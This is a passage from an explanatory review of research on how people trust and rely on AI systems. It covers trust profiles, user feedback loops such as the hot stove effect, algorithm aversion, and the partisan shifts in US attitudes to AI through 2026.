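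The percentages don't describe either country's population, because Sun and colleagues recruited people from online panels and excluded those who had never used generative AI. The Chinese participants were 32 years old on average, and 68% were women. The choice of six groups was also partly a judgement. One standard measure of fit kept improving up to eight groups, the most the researchers tried in this sample, but another test showed no clear benefit from adding a seventh. The method can also divide people into groups when their attitudes vary smoothly.

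Age, sex and education did not significantly predict which profile people belonged to, but how often they used AI for emotional support did. With moderate trusters as the baseline, each step up in frequency multiplied the odds of being a low-risk truster by 1.79 and of being a high-risk truster by 2.55, and cut the odds of being a full-spectrum distruster by more than half. This is partly circular, because the affective trust scale asked whether people liked chatting with AI to relax and whether it was good at emotional support.

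Nationality also predicted membership, but the paper is inconsistent about how. It describes Americans as less likely to belong to four of the profiles, but the odds ratio is below 1 for one and well above 1 for the other three, so they can't all mean "less likely". Its discussion concludes that Chinese participants were more concentrated among the low-risk trusters. That would fit the global survey, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

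### Do people trust AI because they distrust each other?

Distrust of other people might also lead someone to trust AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 undergraduates in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. For each, the students chose one of five guides: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

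The design makes this result hard to interpret. Three of the five options were human, so a student who disliked all three had to choose the chatbot or the voice assistant. She might have had little faith in the chatbot and picked it as the least bad option. The students also never saw any advice, so the study can't show whether they would have followed it.

Sun and colleagues found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. People who were more trusting of strangers and of people in general also trusted AI slightly more (r = 0.12). Both findings could be right, since a trusting person may rate both people and AI highly but still prefer to ask a friend. A study of 55 psychology and nursing students, 45 of them women, is too small and narrow to show that distrust of people explains much of the public's trust in AI.

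### Heavy users who check and heavy users who don't

Some surveys ask people what they do with AI's answers. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,501 adults that Morning Consult conducted from 27 to 30 May. The network is an AI policy forum whose 2026 gala sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and other technology companies.

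In the poll, 18% of adults used AI several times a day. Of these heavy users, 58% had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. That implies a rate of just under a fifth among the remaining adults, including the third of Americans who had never used a chatbot.

Yet daily users were also more likely to say that they always check AI's answers against another source (34%, compared with 15% of all adults). Both findings can be true because they can describe different people. Daily users may include a large group who always check and an even larger group who often don't.

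Heavy users also have more chances to skip a check. Someone who gets 30 answers a week and has a 90% chance of checking each will almost certainly act on at least one unchecked answer, while a much less careful person who gets one answer and has a 50% chance of checking it may well not. Acting on an unchecked answer also isn't always over-reliance, since the answer may have been right.

Gillespie and colleagues found a similar mixture among employees who used AI at work. Those with AI training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, compared with 46% of those without training), but also more likely to report regularly engaging critically with AI (53% compared with 40%). Under-35s reported more complacent or inappropriate use than older employees, even after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, but age explained only about 4% of the variation. The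 measure of complacent or inappropriate use also included hiding AI use from others and uploading company data, which don't involve accepting wrong advice.

### Do these traits predict mistakes?

Researchers have to watch what people do to find out whether these traits predict over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) recruited 200 people to match the American population by age and sex and had them plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan written by ChatGPT for each event, and did so 81% of the time. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how closely each participant's plan resembled the AI's.

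Age was not correlated with reliance (r = 0.00), and reliance did not differ significantly by sex, education or employment. Men were about nine percentage points less likely than women to request the AI's plan (p = 0.045), but with so many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

Participants' general attitudes to AI, including how comfortable they felt relying on it for important tasks, didn't clearly predict how closely they followed its plan either. Their confidence before each event predicted this better. They relied on the AI more when they thought it would plan that event well, and less when they felt able to plan it themselves.

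Demographic differences in reliance may be too small for this experiment to detect, so its result is compatible with the surveys. In NORC's survey, for example, education accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between people's stated willingness to rely on AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.43. If education affected reliance only through trust, and both figures applied to the same people, its correlation with reliance would be about 0.17 × 0.43, or 0.07, which is about 0.5% of the variation in reliance. An experiment would need about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. The analysis of reliance by Colombatto and colleagues covered about 184, enough to make a correlation much above 0.15 unlikely but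 not to rule out a small one.

Copying more of the AI's plan also doesn't necessarily mean making more mistakes. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Participants who requested the plan included that step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who planned alone. This suggests over-reliance, although participants chose whether to request help. The demographic comparisons looked only at who requested the plans and how closely they followed them, so they can't show whether the likelihood of missing the step differed by age or sex.

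Average trust can be misleading because some groups trust AI more than others. In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults search results on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same information, but the researchers told some participants that AI had generated it. Graduates, people who had worked in technology and frequent AI users trusted the AI results more than others did. People who trusted AI more also spent less time evaluating its results, which could lead them to miss errors.

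But reference links raised trust more among people with less education, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as real ones. A group that trusts AI less on average can therefore be easier to mislead in some situations. Li and Aral didn't measure how often each group accepted wrong information and rejected correct information, so their experiment can't show which group made more mistakes overall.

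Women and men can differ one way in stated trust and the opposite way in behaviour. American women say they trust information from AI less than men do, but in the hospital study described earlier, female radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's flags than their male colleagues did. Radiologists are not typical of the public, and neither result shows whether women or men used AI better.

Evidence on personality is mixed too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* cites other studies in which people more inclined to trust technology relied more on correct advice. That would mean they under-rely on AI less, but they might also accept more of its wrong advice.

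An employer who used such averages to decide which staff to warn about AI would often choose the wrong people. In NORC's survey, 39% of graduates had little or no trust in AI information, while 41% of people with a high school education or less had at least some. The employer would also treat staff unequally because of traits that are weak predictors of how they use AI. Testing each person directly would be more informative. *Adjust for Trust* describes work by Swaroop and colleagues that uses probe questions to estimate how likely a particular user is to over-rely on AI later.

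## Why does using the same system not bring people to the same level of trust?

People often differ in how much they trust the same AI system even after long use, partly because their trust affects what they learn about it. Someone who distrusts the system may stop using it and never find out that it works, and someone who trusts it may miss its failures because they have stopped checking. People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

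### How trust affects what people see

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People rarely use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing even if it sometimes fails. A small initial difference in trust can therefore have a large effect if it leads one person to switch the system on and another to do the job by hand.

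There is good evidence that people's trust predicts how much they rely on a system. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed 30 patients with help from a simulated AI. After each diagnosis, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

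People can escape the loop more easily if they can see how well the system works while they aren't relying on it. Gao and Lee (2006) give two examples in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. Air traffic controllers can watch how well a radar works even when they ignore it, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. A chatbot is more like the photocopier, since people who stop asking it questions stop seeing its answers.

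In Gao and Lee's model, an operator prefers automation when she trusts it more than she trusts herself:

Trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × current belief about the automation

Preference = trust − self-confidence

The parameter s sets how quickly trust follows belief, and self-confidence follows the same kind of rule. The operator switches to manual control when her preference for automation falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above θ. Her belief follows the automation's real capability while she can see that capability, and otherwise drifts back towards where it started.

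Suppose the automation's capability is 1.0 and an operator's is 0.6, so her preference for the automation is 0.4. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. With s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27, two values that Gao and Lee used, and without the model's random fluctuations, her preference falls to 0, then −0.2, then −0.3, and she takes over at the third step. If she can see the automation working again once engineers repair it, her preference rises to 0.05, 0.23 and 0.31, and she returns to it after three steps. If she can tell that it works only by using it, and her belief about its capability closes 2% of the gap to its starting value at each step, she returns after about 90 steps.

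Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant, either automatically or by hand. Within a trial, they tended to stick with one method. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much they used the automation, though the researchers chose some of its settings to fit the data. The slow return to hidden automation comes from a simulation, not an experiment, but it would help explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some earlier studies but not others.

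### How bad luck can separate identical users

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March call a similar trap the hot stove effect. People repeat what has worked for them and avoid what hasn't. They discover their mistake when an option first looks better than it is, because they keep trying it, but when an option first looks worse than it is, they stop trying it and the mistake lasts.

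A worked example shows how far luck alone can separate people. Imagine many identical users of an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each user is right 70% of the time when working alone, and gives up on the AI once she thinks it is less accurate than that. At first she expects it to be right 75% of the time, but she holds this view only weakly, as if she had seen it give three right answers and one wrong one. Statisticians call this a Beta(3, 1) belief. After s right answers and f wrong ones,

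Expected accuracy = (3 + s) ÷ (4 + s + f)

| First answers | Share of users | Expected accuracy | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | Quits |
| Right, then wrong | 16% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | Quits |
| Right, then right | 64% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% | Continues |

So 36% of identical users quit within two uses and learn nothing more. Others quit later, for example after two right answers followed by two wrong ones, which lower the accuracy they expect to 63%. In the long run about 55% quit, while the rest correctly conclude that the AI is right about 80% of the time. The users who quit updated their beliefs in the same way as those who stayed.

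Many users who quit would return if they could still see the AI's answers. A user whose first answer from the AI was wrong would need to see only two right ones to raise her estimate to 71% and start using it again.

This can happen even if people don't quit completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who draws two random payoffs with a true average of zero. She draws ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more otherwise. Her overall average ends up below zero about 59% of the time, because one extra draw does little to correct a bad start. Denrell also shows that if learners update their beliefs perfectly, their average belief is unbiased, but most of them can still end up below it. Average trust can therefore look about right even when most people trust too little.

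### Users who miss the mistakes

Now suppose other users accept everything the AI says and notice only a quarter of its mistakes. The AI is still wrong 20% of the time, but they see mistakes in only 5% of cases, so it looks 95% accurate to them. Only about 10% of these users quit within two uses. The longer the others continue, the more certain they become that the AI is 95% accurate, which is 15 points too high.

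Two users who start with the same belief about the same AI can therefore reach different conclusions, one believing that it is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. Growing trust is not good evidence that a system deserves it, which is one reason the fall in radiologists' rejection rates described earlier is hard to interpret.

### What the model leaves out

The 36% figure depends heavily on how weakly users hold their first opinion, so it is not an estimate of how many real people give up on AI. If they held it ten times as firmly, nobody would quit within two uses, and it would take three wrong answers in a row to make someone quit at the start.

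The model also assumes that users never return, but real users may return because a colleague tells them the system is good or their employer requires them to use it. They can also use it for only some tasks, and they may find some mistakes much more alarming than others. A user who thought ahead would keep trying the AI a little longer than the model assumes, because finding out that it works would benefit her for years.

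### When people see the whole record

Showing people an AI's record can make them trust it less, so lack of information is not the only problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found this effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

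The model was more accurate than the participants in all five experiments, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Even people who saw it outperform a human were less likely to choose it than people who had seen none of its results, although in one experiment that difference could have been chance. In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered average confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

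The hot stove effect can't explain this, because participants saw both good and bad predictions before they chose. They seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. They may also have expected too much of the model. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so someone hoping for near-perfect answers would have seen it fail repeatedly.

People do not always react more harshly to an algorithm's failure than to a human's. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found that people were about equally willing to follow an algorithm and a human adviser at first. After both failed on the seventh day, adoption of each fell back to roughly its starting level and then partly recovered. The participants came from an online work platform, so they may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

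### Different conclusions from the same feedback

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) studied how trust changed over 100 rounds of a task. Their 130 participants looked for people in drone photographs with the help of an automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They also used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. After every round, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

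Chung and Yang fitted a version of the Beta model to each person, with separate weights for the detector's successes and failures, then sorted people by average trust and by how well the model predicted it. They found 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's performance fairly smoothly, 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down.

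On average, the Bayesian decision makers gave successes and failures about equal weight, but the disbelievers gave a failure about 15 times as much weight as a success. Their average settings imply that trust started at about 0.64 for the Bayesian decision makers and 0.18 for the disbelievers. After 66 successes and 34 failures, it would be about 0.66 and 0.15, a slightly wider gap.

The disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78% of rounds, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they did worse at the joystick task, probably because checking took time away from it.

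The same three types appeared in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) and *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022). But these types, like the six trust profiles described earlier, may differ only by degree. Someone's type is also hard to predict. Chung and Yang's prediction from seven personal traits was 70% accurate, but 91 of the 130 people (70%) were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that type would do about as well overall.

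Some people's stated beliefs don't respond to feedback at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks, such as correcting grammar. After each task, they learned whether the AI was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67% of cases. When it did, it usually moved in the direction of the evidence.

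People who never changed their estimate were off by 29.5 percentage points on average, both at the start and at the end. The others were off by an average of 30.5 points at the start and 21.1 at the end. Some people whose estimates didn't change may still have changed their minds slightly, since people often give round numbers. AI literacy and general trust in automation didn't predict whose estimates stayed the same.

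### Physicians and a misleading label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was wrong. In two experiments, 223 doctors decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

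| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who compared these overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

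That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctors did. But doctors treated an average of about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and left only about 7 untreated, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had few untreated patients for comparison. Doctors who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug as more effective. Vinas and colleagues think that treating more patients may have caused the higher ratings, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

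The doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested. The experiments also had no comparison group with labels from another source, and members of the public had made similar mistakes in an earlier study that didn't attribute the labels to AI. The experiments therefore show that a label can influence what people learn from experience, but not that AI labels have more influence than others.

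### Self-confidence as a second cause of rejection

People can also reject a system they trust because they trust themselves more. In the worked example, users quit when their estimate of the AI's accuracy fell below 70%, because they were right 70% of the time on their own. A user who believed she was right 80% of the time would never start, since she would expect the AI to be right only 75% of the time. Among users who believed they were right 60% of the time, only 4% would quit within two uses.

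Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment that paid people under different rules. Some earned money whenever a prediction came within 20 percentile points of the truth, an easier target than the others had. People with the easier target were more confident in their own predictions and less likely to choose the model, but no less confident in the model. People also seemed more willing to choose the model when the alternative was another participant's predictions instead of their own.

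*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overestimate their own competence can fail to rely on AI appropriately. Chung and Yang's disbelievers finished more confident in their performance than the Bayesian decision makers (5.1 versus 4.1 out of 7), even though they scored lower overall.

Self-confidence also changes with use. In the juice plant, operators became more confident in manual control when faults in the automation gave them practice at it. People who use AI a lot can instead lose confidence in themselves. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a chatbot, participants' confidence in their own ability fell by about 0.12 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their trust in the AI rose by 0.11. If both effects last, sceptics who work without AI will become more confident in themselves and heavy users less confident.

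The same mistake can also affect experts and novices differently. In an experiment described in CUHK Business School's *Training and AI Aversion*, trained experts reduced the weight they gave to AI advice more sharply than a control group did after seeing the AI do badly. They also relied on it more after it outperformed them.

### Why old experience can mislead

Experience with one version of an AI may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose someone has used a system 100 times and it was right 60% of the time. An update then raises its accuracy to 90%. If she gives every use equal weight, she will estimate its accuracy at only 65% after 20 uses of the new version, and her estimate will take 200 uses to reach 80%. Someone who stopped using the old version won't notice the improvement.

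Improving a system can also lead people to trust it too much. Suppose the old version was wrong 20% of the time and the user caught half its mistakes, often because the wording was clumsy. The new version is wrong 10% of the time but writes well, and she catches only a tenth of its mistakes. It makes half as many mistakes as before, but she notices 90% fewer.

Uneven ability causes similar problems even if the system never changes. If an AI is right 95% of the time about emails and 60% of the time about tax, someone who asks it 90 questions about emails and ten about tax will find it right about 92% of the time. Someone who asks 90 about tax and ten about emails will find it right about 64% of the time. Each average is correct for that person's mix of questions, but the first person may trust the AI too much on tax, and the second may stop using it for emails as well.

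Forgetting old experience faster helps people keep up with a changing system, but also makes them more likely to overreact to a few unlucky failures. Denrell and March found that slower learning protects people from rejecting good options too early but makes them more likely to persist with bad ones, so no single speed of learning prevents both errors.

### When feedback does correct trust

Feedback works best when people find out whether the advice was right even if they rejected it, and people can apparently learn from advice they didn't take. In the data reanalysed by Biswas and colleagues, participants found out after every task whether the AI's advice was right. Their estimates changed about as often after they had rejected its help (33% of the time) as after they had accepted it (30%).

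Users also need to see many similar cases to judge how reliable an AI is. An AI that is right 80% of the time could easily get 13 to 19 of its first 20 answers right, or 65% to 95%, so two careful users could reasonably disagree about its reliability. After 100 answers, the likely range narrows to between 72% and 88%. Few people ask 100 questions of the same kind before the AI is next updated, and in many jobs they never learn the right answer.

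An employer could pool results from all its staff and report them separately for each task and version of the AI. This would reduce the role of luck, but sceptics may pay little attention. In the aircraft experiment, low-trust participants barely responded to being told that an AI was well tested. Letting sceptics predict the AI's answers and then see the results might work better, but this would need testing.

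There is little evidence about what happens over months or years. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions test people in a single session. It describes one longer study, by Riedl and Bogert, that followed chess players who used AI feedback. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with the feedback.

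## Has trust in AI divided along party lines?

People's trust in AI also seems to change with party politics, which has little to do with how well AI works. In the United States, Republicans now express more confidence in AI than Democrats do, the reverse of two years ago. But the gap is still small, and there is little evidence that it affects how people use AI advice in everyday tasks.

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%.

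Republicans replaced Democrats as the more confident party, but the gap between the two only grew from 11 points to 12. There was therefore hardly any polarization, in the sense of groups moving further apart. If nobody changed party, a swap of this size requires only about one in eight Democrats to lose confidence and one in nine Republicans to gain it.

Party is also a poor guide to what a particular person thinks. It accounts for just over 1% of the variation in answers among Democrats and Republicans, about the same as in 2024. A randomly chosen Democrat and Republican will give the same answer about half the time, and about a fifth of the time only the Democrat will be confident.

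The Rutgers surveys recruited people through an online market research company rather than by random sampling. The researchers set quotas for traits such as age and region but not for party, so the Democrats in one survey may differ from those in the other. Still, surveys of random samples have found changes in the same direction.

### One movement, several patterns

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in June 2025 that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 and February 2026 to questions about the government and AI companies. Taken one at a time, the results seem to conflict:

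| Question | Democrats | Republicans | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers, 2024 to 2026) | 56% to 44% | 45% to 56% | Swapped places |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026) | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% | Swapped places |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026) | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | Moved apart |
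| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2023 to 2025) | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% | Moved together |

In every row, Democrats became more wary and Republicans became less wary. The parties began almost level on AI companies, so these opposite shifts drove them apart. On AI in daily life, Republicans began 13 points more concerned, so similar shifts brought the parties level. They may have been equally concerned in 2025 only because their trends were crossing around that time.

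National averages do not show whether the parties have moved apart. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59% in both years because the two parties' changes cancelled out. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center, but Democrats and Republicans could both have become more worried without moving further apart.

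The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, fits the table's row on AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, among others. Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 with only 1 point between the parties, so the Washington Times (2026) can't be right about Anthropic when it concludes from the poll that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

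### Polls from autumn 2026

By autumn, Democrats seemed to have become more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from later that month, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

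In May, YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap on that question, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying AI was moving too fast. The polls used different samples, which may explain some of the difference. But in the months between them, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one.

Republican opinion of AI was unstable in autumn 2026. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. This figure fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026, then rose to +15 in early October. The recovery came weeks after a summit at which Trump told technology companies that they should regulate themselves.

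The summit may have helped, but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The figure for all Americans also rose by 10 points, so part of the recovery wasn't specific to Republicans. Chance may also have played a part, because if each poll included about 400 Republicans, sampling error alone could move the Republican result by up to about 13 points.

Voters also hadn't settled on which party they trusted to deal with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% chose Republicans and 40% chose Democrats. A few weeks later, a Navigator Research poll put Democrats ahead by 32% to 23%, with 44% trusting neither party or unsure.

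### Why both parties want strict rules

In a Rutgers survey in the summer of 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks. An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll earlier that year found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Among Republicans, 56% were confident in AI and 57% wanted it strictly regulated, so at least 13% gave both answers. The two views are compatible, since someone can expect AI to serve the public because they expect the law to make it do so.

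Democrats and Republicans also share some fears about AI. About 8 in 10 Americans said in the September poll that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both.

The agreement could weaken once politicians propose particular laws. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to stress environmental harm. Many Democrats seem to want strict rules from a government they don't believe can regulate AI well. If the separate surveys' results applied to the same group of Democrats, at least 36% of that group would hold both views.

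### Party leaders and company owners

The timing suggests that party leaders influenced the change. Between the two Rutgers surveys, a Republican president who champions AI replaced a Democratic one. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Democratic leaders sent a less clear signal, and Rothschild describes them as "all over the map".

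People may also feel better about many things when their own party is in power. CCCR, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, compared the same people's answers in October 2024 and spring 2026 (CCCR, 2026). Democrats and Republicans had largely swapped views on the health of the economy, while independents had barely moved. Confidence in AI may have shifted between the parties for the same reason, in which case it could shift back under a Democratic president.

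Trust in regulators depends partly on who is in charge. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%, so Democrats were more likely to trust it than their own country.

But Republican voters haven't followed their leaders on everything, since most still want the strict regulation that Trump opposes. Leaders may find it easier to change people's feelings about AI than their policy preferences.

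How people feel about the leaders of AI companies might also explain some of the gap. Navigator Research found that Elon Musk, who owns X, had a net rating of +31 among Republicans and −20 among all Americans. But 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so opinions of him can't be most people's reason for liking or disliking the company.

Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic scores only 1 point apart, even though the company had clashed with the Trump administration. Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If voters simply copied their leaders, Republicans should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. But many voters may not have heard of the dispute, and without it Republicans might have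 rated Anthropic much higher than Democrats did, as they do OpenAI.

John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios that every AI firm except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". But The Washington Times notes that Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

There is less evidence from other countries. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a survey by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects, such as whether it would help workers or replace them. These beliefs correlated with political preferences, so the link between AI and politics isn't limited to the United States. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether a gap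 is growing.

The link between party and trust in AI may be weaker where politicians argue less about AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares Germany and the United States and describes the regulation of online content as less politicised in Germany, although the German Green Party has campaigned for strong rules.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether people reject AI advice because they think it comes from the other political side, which surveys can't show. The 2,144 American adults they studied in December 2025 and January 2026 each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive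 but truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group saw no message about bias. The second read that AI systems may be biased in general, despite efforts to prevent it. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about Altman's politics, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

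Using only true facts, the researchers could make Altman look like an opponent to either side. Republicans read that he had compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation:

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
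|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval: 9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The share of people who abandoned the belief completely fell from 34.4% with no message to 22.1% with the strongest one. The general warning about bias made almost no difference. The details about Altman added so little that chance could explain it, which is another reason to doubt that views of company owners matter much.

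The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and on strong and weak supporters of each party. Participants' prior trust in AI didn't change the effect either. After the strongest warning, people wrote more and argued back more, but didn't seem more dismissive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison see the extra arguing as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable doubt, since someone who sincerely believes that an adviser is slanted also has good reason to question it.

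If the economists are right, these warnings increased under-reliance, because ChatGPT was giving correct advice and more people rejected it. The same warnings might have helped if ChatGPT had been arguing for a misconception, but the researchers didn't test that. They also tested only one short conversation with one model. Even with the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its influence.

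### Which party uses which chatbot?

If people distrust chatbots they associate with the other side, they may choose one that seems to be on theirs. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok, which Musk's company xAI develops, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity.

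When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. Neither was clearly more reliable. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

*@Grok Is This True?* also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not when they knew Perplexity had.

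Republicans who choose Grok for its politics may not get the slant they expect. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in how language models discuss contentious topics. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, by a researcher who has worked on such assessments, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

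*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's political match with its users affects how much they rely on it. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots, one drawing on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News. When 293 people could choose between them, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

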